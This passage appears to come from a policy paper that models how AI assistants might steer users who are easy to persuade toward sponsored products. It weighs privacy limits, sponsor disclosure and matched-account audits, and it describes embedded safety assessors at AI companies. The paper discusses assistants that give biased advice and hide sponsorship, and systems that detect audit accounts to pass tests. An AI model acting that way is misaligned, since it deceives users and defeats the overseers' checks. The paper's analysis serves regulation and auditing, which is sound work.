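The theory fits best when a business chooses a model for work it can check, such as writing software or answering routine customer questions. The business can test several providers on thousands of its own cases and sign a contract with one. This is close to the setting of the third theorem, which needs no extra assumption about who knows what. The theorem does assume that the rule stays fixed, so the business must repeat the tests when a provider updates its model.

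Openly released models fit the commitment assumption better, because their weights can't change without the user's knowledge. But anyone can download the same weights, so these models count as common rules and require the stronger condition on providers' interests.

Competition may do less to improve personal advice to consumers. It should work best for facts that any assistant can look up, such as a phone plan's terms. But users choose a plan only once every year or two, rarely find out what another plan would have cost them, and may have a long history with only one assistant. Under those conditions, a developer could keep giving worse advice without losing users.

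Providers' sources of income also matter. If every assistant earned money from phone companies' ads and those ads affected its answers, users would have to hope that the sponsors' interests offset each other. OpenAI says that the ads in ChatGPT don't affect its answers. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions and nothing from a sale has little reason to recommend an unsuitable plan. If its interests in the purchase match the user's, it satisfies the weights condition by itself, because it can have all the weight. Assistants with sponsors would then have to match its advice or lose users who can tell the difference. This pressure would be weaker on free assistants, because their users would have to pay for a subscription to switch.

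## Rules that would limit unequal disclosure, and their effects

Competition helps users least when their own assistant knows them much better than any rival does. A government that wants to protect these users could limit the data a developer may use, require it to treat people alike, make it reveal its sponsors, or check its answers with test accounts. Any of these measures can fail, and some versions would reduce the developer's sales without making any user better off.

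### Limiting what the developer knows

In the market where half the users are trusting and half cautious, the best common rule made 40 sales per 100 users and gave each trusting user a surplus of 0.10. Personalised rules raised sales to 50 and eliminated that surplus, but they required the developer to recognise every user's type. Suppose the developer can only guess a user's type, and is right with probability a for both types.

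At least half of the users the developer labels cautious really are cautious, so it keeps using the strict rule for them and sells to 40 in 100. The strict rule would also sell to 40 in 100 of the users labeled trusting. If a fraction *a* of those users really are trusting, the relaxed rule sells to 60 in 100 of that fraction and to none of the others, or 60*a* in 100 overall. The developer therefore switches to the relaxed rule for users labeled trusting only if 60*a* is more than 40, which means *a* is above 2/3. Otherwise, it uses the strict rule for everyone, as it would without profiling.

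Above that level, average sales per 100 users are (60a + 40)/2 = 20 + 30a, where a is the accuracy. Trusting users keep their surplus of 0.10 only if the developer mistakes them for cautious users, so their average surplus is 0.10 × (1 − a). With an accuracy of 0.8, sales are 44 and the surplus is 0.02.

Each trusting user's surplus drops from 0.10 to about 0.03 as soon as accuracy passes 2/3. A privacy law that cut accuracy from 0.9 to 0.7 would raise that surplus by only 0.02, while a further cut to 0.65 would raise it by another 0.07.

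The calculations so far assume that users know which rule the developer is applying to them. If it hides the label and uses the same word, "recommended", under both rules, users have to judge a recommendation by the average of the two. The developer can then do better with the same data. At an accuracy of 0.8, it can recommend the plan to 36.7 of the 70 unsuited users in every 100 it labels trusting, and to 3.3 of the 70 in every 100 it labels cautious. Truly trusting users then get an average of 0.8 × 36.7 + 0.2 × 3.3 = 30 bad recommendations per 100 users, and truly cautious users get 10, the same numbers as under perfect profiling.

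| Accuracy of the guess | Sales per 100 users, label known | Surplus of a trusting user, label known | Sales per 100 users, label hidden | Surplus of a trusting user, label hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.10 | 42.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.03 | 46.7 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 0.02 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A limit on data therefore works better if users can also see how the developer has classified them.

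Limits on data can also make advice worse, because the assistant needs some of the same records to judge whether the plan suits the user. Strack and Yang (2024) worked out how much a message can reveal about one thing while revealing nothing about another. Xu and Zhao (2025) explain in *Privacy-Constrained Signals* that every such message is a blurred or rearranged version of one that reports where a person ranks within their own group. *Private Private Information* (2021) gives the example of a recommender who wants to tell an employer how qualified an applicant is without revealing a sensitive attribute.

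Suppose the plan suits 40 in 100 trusting users and 20 in 100 cautious ones. A system that passed on "suits" or "doesn't suit" would leak the user's type, because two thirds of the users it suits are trusting. It could instead rank the users in each group by fit and report only the rank:

- top 20 percent: the plan suits everyone, trusting or cautious;
- next 20 percent: it suits all the trusting users and none of the cautious ones;
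- bottom 60 percent: it suits nobody.

Each message is equally common in both groups, so it does not reveal the user's type. The messages still reveal fit with certainty for 80 percent of users and leave even odds for the rest. The ranks can be paired differently, for example by matching the top of one group with the bottom of the other. But no message that protects the user's type is more useful for every decision than all of these rankings. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) attributes this result to Strack and Yang.

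Xu and Zhao extend the method to laws that permit some leakage. The sender first releases the permitted information about the sensitive fact, revealing as little else as it can, and then adds a message that reveals nothing more about that fact. In the phone plan example, a law could let the developer be up to two thirds sure of a user's type without harming trusting users, as long as those users knew their label.

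This seems hard to apply to a chatbot, because the same model reads the whole conversation and makes the recommendation, with no separate system in between. From a sentence like "I got stuck in a bad contract last year," the model learns about both the user's needs and their caution.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use no more personal data than is needed for a stated purpose, which is a weak limit when the purpose is personal advice. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't profile the user. ChatGPT became a very large search engine under the Act on August 31, 2026, and has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under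 Digital Services Act*.

An option without profiling may not help the users who need it. In the phone plan example, cautious users get no surplus either way, so they have no reason to choose it. If only trusting users choose it, the developer knows that everyone without a profile is trusting and gives them the relaxed rule. The option protects trusting users only if cautious users make up at least a third of the people who choose it.

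### Treating users alike

A developer could satisfy a badly drafted duty of equal treatment without changing anything. For example, the rule "use the strict standard for anyone who has asked three sceptical questions" applies to everybody but still personalises the answers. The law has to specify which facts about a user may affect which answers.

Whether the duty helps depends on why the developer treats people differently. If it is exploiting trusting users, a common rule protects them only when at least a third of users are cautious. Below that share, the rule only reduces the developer's sales. If the developer is protecting other people, as with verified access to hacking tools, a common rule can take useful help away from thousands of honest users. If the difference is a training error, such as a different answer for people who write in a dialect, the only loss from a duty to fix it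 is the cost of the repair.

Neither the United States nor the EU has a general duty of this kind. American law bans discrimination by race, sex and some other characteristics in particular areas, including credit and housing, and EU law bans it by race and sex in the supply of many goods and services. Being easy to persuade isn't a protected characteristic, though it may overlap with age or disability. The EU's AI Act comes closer by banning AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this ban among those in effect since February 2025. The ban applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely, so it is more likely to cover steering a poor user to a payday loan than a trusting one to a phone contract.

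There are reasonable arguments for leaving developers free to segment users. Personal advice is impossible if everyone has to get the same answer. Collina and colleagues showed that rivals that know a user well can make that user a better offer. Segmentation can also produce a larger total gain when profits are counted. If each sale is worth 1 to the phone company and the developer together, and a unit of profit matters as much as a unit of user surplus, perfect personalised rules create a total of 0.50 per user, compared with 0.45 under the common rule.

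That last argument depends on very accurate profiling. When users know their label, the total under profiling is 0.25 + 0.25a, where a is the profiling accuracy, so it equals the common rule's 0.45 only when accuracy reaches 0.8. At an accuracy of 0.7, the total is 0.425, because many cautious users get a relaxed recommendation they won't act on. The developer still prefers profiling, since it makes 41 sales instead of 40.

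The main objections to segmentation are that it harms the people who are easiest to persuade, and that they can't find out others get better advice because each user sees only their own messages. A narrow duty seems easier to defend than a general one. A developer recommending something it earns money from would be forbidden to use signs that a person is easy to persuade, but could still use facts about fit, age or the risk of misuse. Bergemann and Bonatti's cohorts are similar in that they showed sellers whom a buyer preferred but not how strongly.

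### Revealing the sponsor or the rule

Disclosing a sponsor helps users who didn't know there was one. Suppose users think the assistant is neutral and follow all its advice. The developer then recommends the plan to all 100, and they lose 0.20 each on average. If they learn of the fee and reason correctly about it, the developer has to return to its 60-sale rule, and users break even on average.

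The label can work even if some users miss it. If a share n of users notice it, the developer can keep the 60-sale rule, which persuades everyone, or recommend the plan to all users and sell only to those who missed the label, making 100 × (1 − n) sales. The first option is at least as profitable when n is 40 percent or more. In the chatbot experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues, 51.7 percent of participants noticed the ad labels, which would be enough if they all knew what to conclude from them. But a developer that could tell which users overlook labels would recommend the plan to all of them.

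Publishing the disclosure rule would give users the numbers they need to judge a recommendation, but only if they believe the rule applies to their own conversation. A regulator could go further and require accurate recommendations, though Peitz and Sobolev found that this can lower total surplus.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice, and an omission can be enough. A travel website whose assistant promoted sponsored flights without mentioning the sponsorship, as the models in tests by Wu and colleagues often did, would be taking a serious legal risk. A website that clearly labelled the same recommendation as sponsored would be much safer, even if the flight cost twice as much.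 The law doesn't generally require the website to disclose how often its recommendations are good.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation is narrow. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an AI system breaks it only by using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company doesn't have to intend to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban could therefore apply to a developer that ends up with misleading answers by keeping whichever version sells more. However, a bad phone contract probably isn't significant harm, and a truthful recommendation under a known rule probably isn't deceptive.

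| Law | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (US) | No deceptive practices | Applies | How often a labelled recommendation is right |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerabilities | Applies since February 2025 | Small losses, even to many people |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots must tell people they are AI | Applies since August 2, 2026 | Who pays for the advice |
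| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Due for ChatGPT by January 2027 | Perhaps answers given without a web search |
| DSA, Article 38 | An option without profiling | Due for ChatGPT by January 2027 | Users whose choice of that option reveals their type |
| DSA, Article 39 | A public repository of ads | Due for ChatGPT by January 2027 | Bias in the answer above the ad |

*EU introduces world’s first AI law* (Tridwip, 2026) gives the start date for Article 50. The Article also requires companies to label deepfakes and mark AI-generated content, but users who know they are talking to a machine still don't know whose interests it serves.

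Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain why the DSA's reach is uncertain. ChatGPT qualified through its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. They argue that plain chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and that the model's design is open to scrutiny in any case. Article 25 of the DSA, which bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, doesn't automatically apply to ChatGPT, because it covers online platforms and ChatGPT was designated as a search engine, a separate legal category.

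### Testing with matched accounts

An auditor can look for unequal disclosure without any help from the developer. The auditor creates pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as how cautious the user sounds, asks each the same question and compares how often the assistant recommends the product. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

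The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the stated size (80 percent power). For rates of 64 and 49 percent, roughly what Wu and colleagues found for richer and poorer customers, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4803 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170.

| Recommendation rates | Where the gap might arise | Trials per group |
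|---|---|---|
| 43% and 14% | Phone plan, trusting and cautious users it doesn't suit | 35 |
| 60% and 40% | Phone plan, all trusting and cautious users | 94 |
| 64% and 49% | Sponsored flights, richer and poorer customers | 170 |
| 55% and 50% | A small gap | 1,560 |

An auditor who creates test accounts only for users the plan doesn't suit needs about a third as many trials as one who tests a random mix, because users the plan does suit get the recommendation whichever group they are in. Small gaps between groups take many more trials to detect, since the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap. They may still be worth finding, because a gap of five percentage points across ten million users is 500,000 recommendations.

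The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but repeated questions to one account aren't. If an auditor asks each account m questions and the answers within an account have a correlation of r, the required number of trials rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Finding the small gap would then take about 4,530 trials from 227 accounts in each group, all with believable histories, and the developer might change the model before the auditor finished.

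Even a well-run audit measures only a difference between sets of accounts, which doesn't by itself show the cause. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues to the same race or gender often led to opposite conclusions, so an auditor should signal each characteristic in several ways. A developer could also detect test accounts and treat them well, as Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests.

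Access to real records would avoid the problem of artificial accounts. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's designation brings it under the DSA's rules on data access, which let vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using these rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A similar request about ChatGPT would have to connect unequal answers to a systemic risk, such as harm to fundamental rights or public health, and a few bad phone contracts might not qualify.

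### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

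OpenAI named four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their published assignments are about whether models are safe and under control:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has provisionally agreed to test its monitoring again.
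- Goodfire is analysing the inside of models to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.
- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

None of these assignments calls for comparing what different users are told. Transluce's comes closest, since a test for manipulation could include a sponsor and several kinds of user, but Transluce's job is to judge OpenAI's existing tests. METR's November report on Anthropic covered how much AI is speeding up the company's research. OpenAI's earlier programme, described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), focused on biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming.

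The companies also control part of what the assessors can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing. But a company with a good commercial reason for secrecy can still withhold evidence without readers concluding that the evidence was bad.

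Transluce's terms are tighter (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that are only used internally. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

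The ban on publishing results about internal models would matter little here, because unequal disclosure concerns products already in use. An assessor with the right remit could read the system prompts, see which user data reach the model, and check whether the company had selected a version because it sold more. The assessor could then use matched accounts to measure how much any difference affected the answers. These checks would mostly require access to the product and advertising teams, but the current assignments centre on training, safety tests and monitoring.
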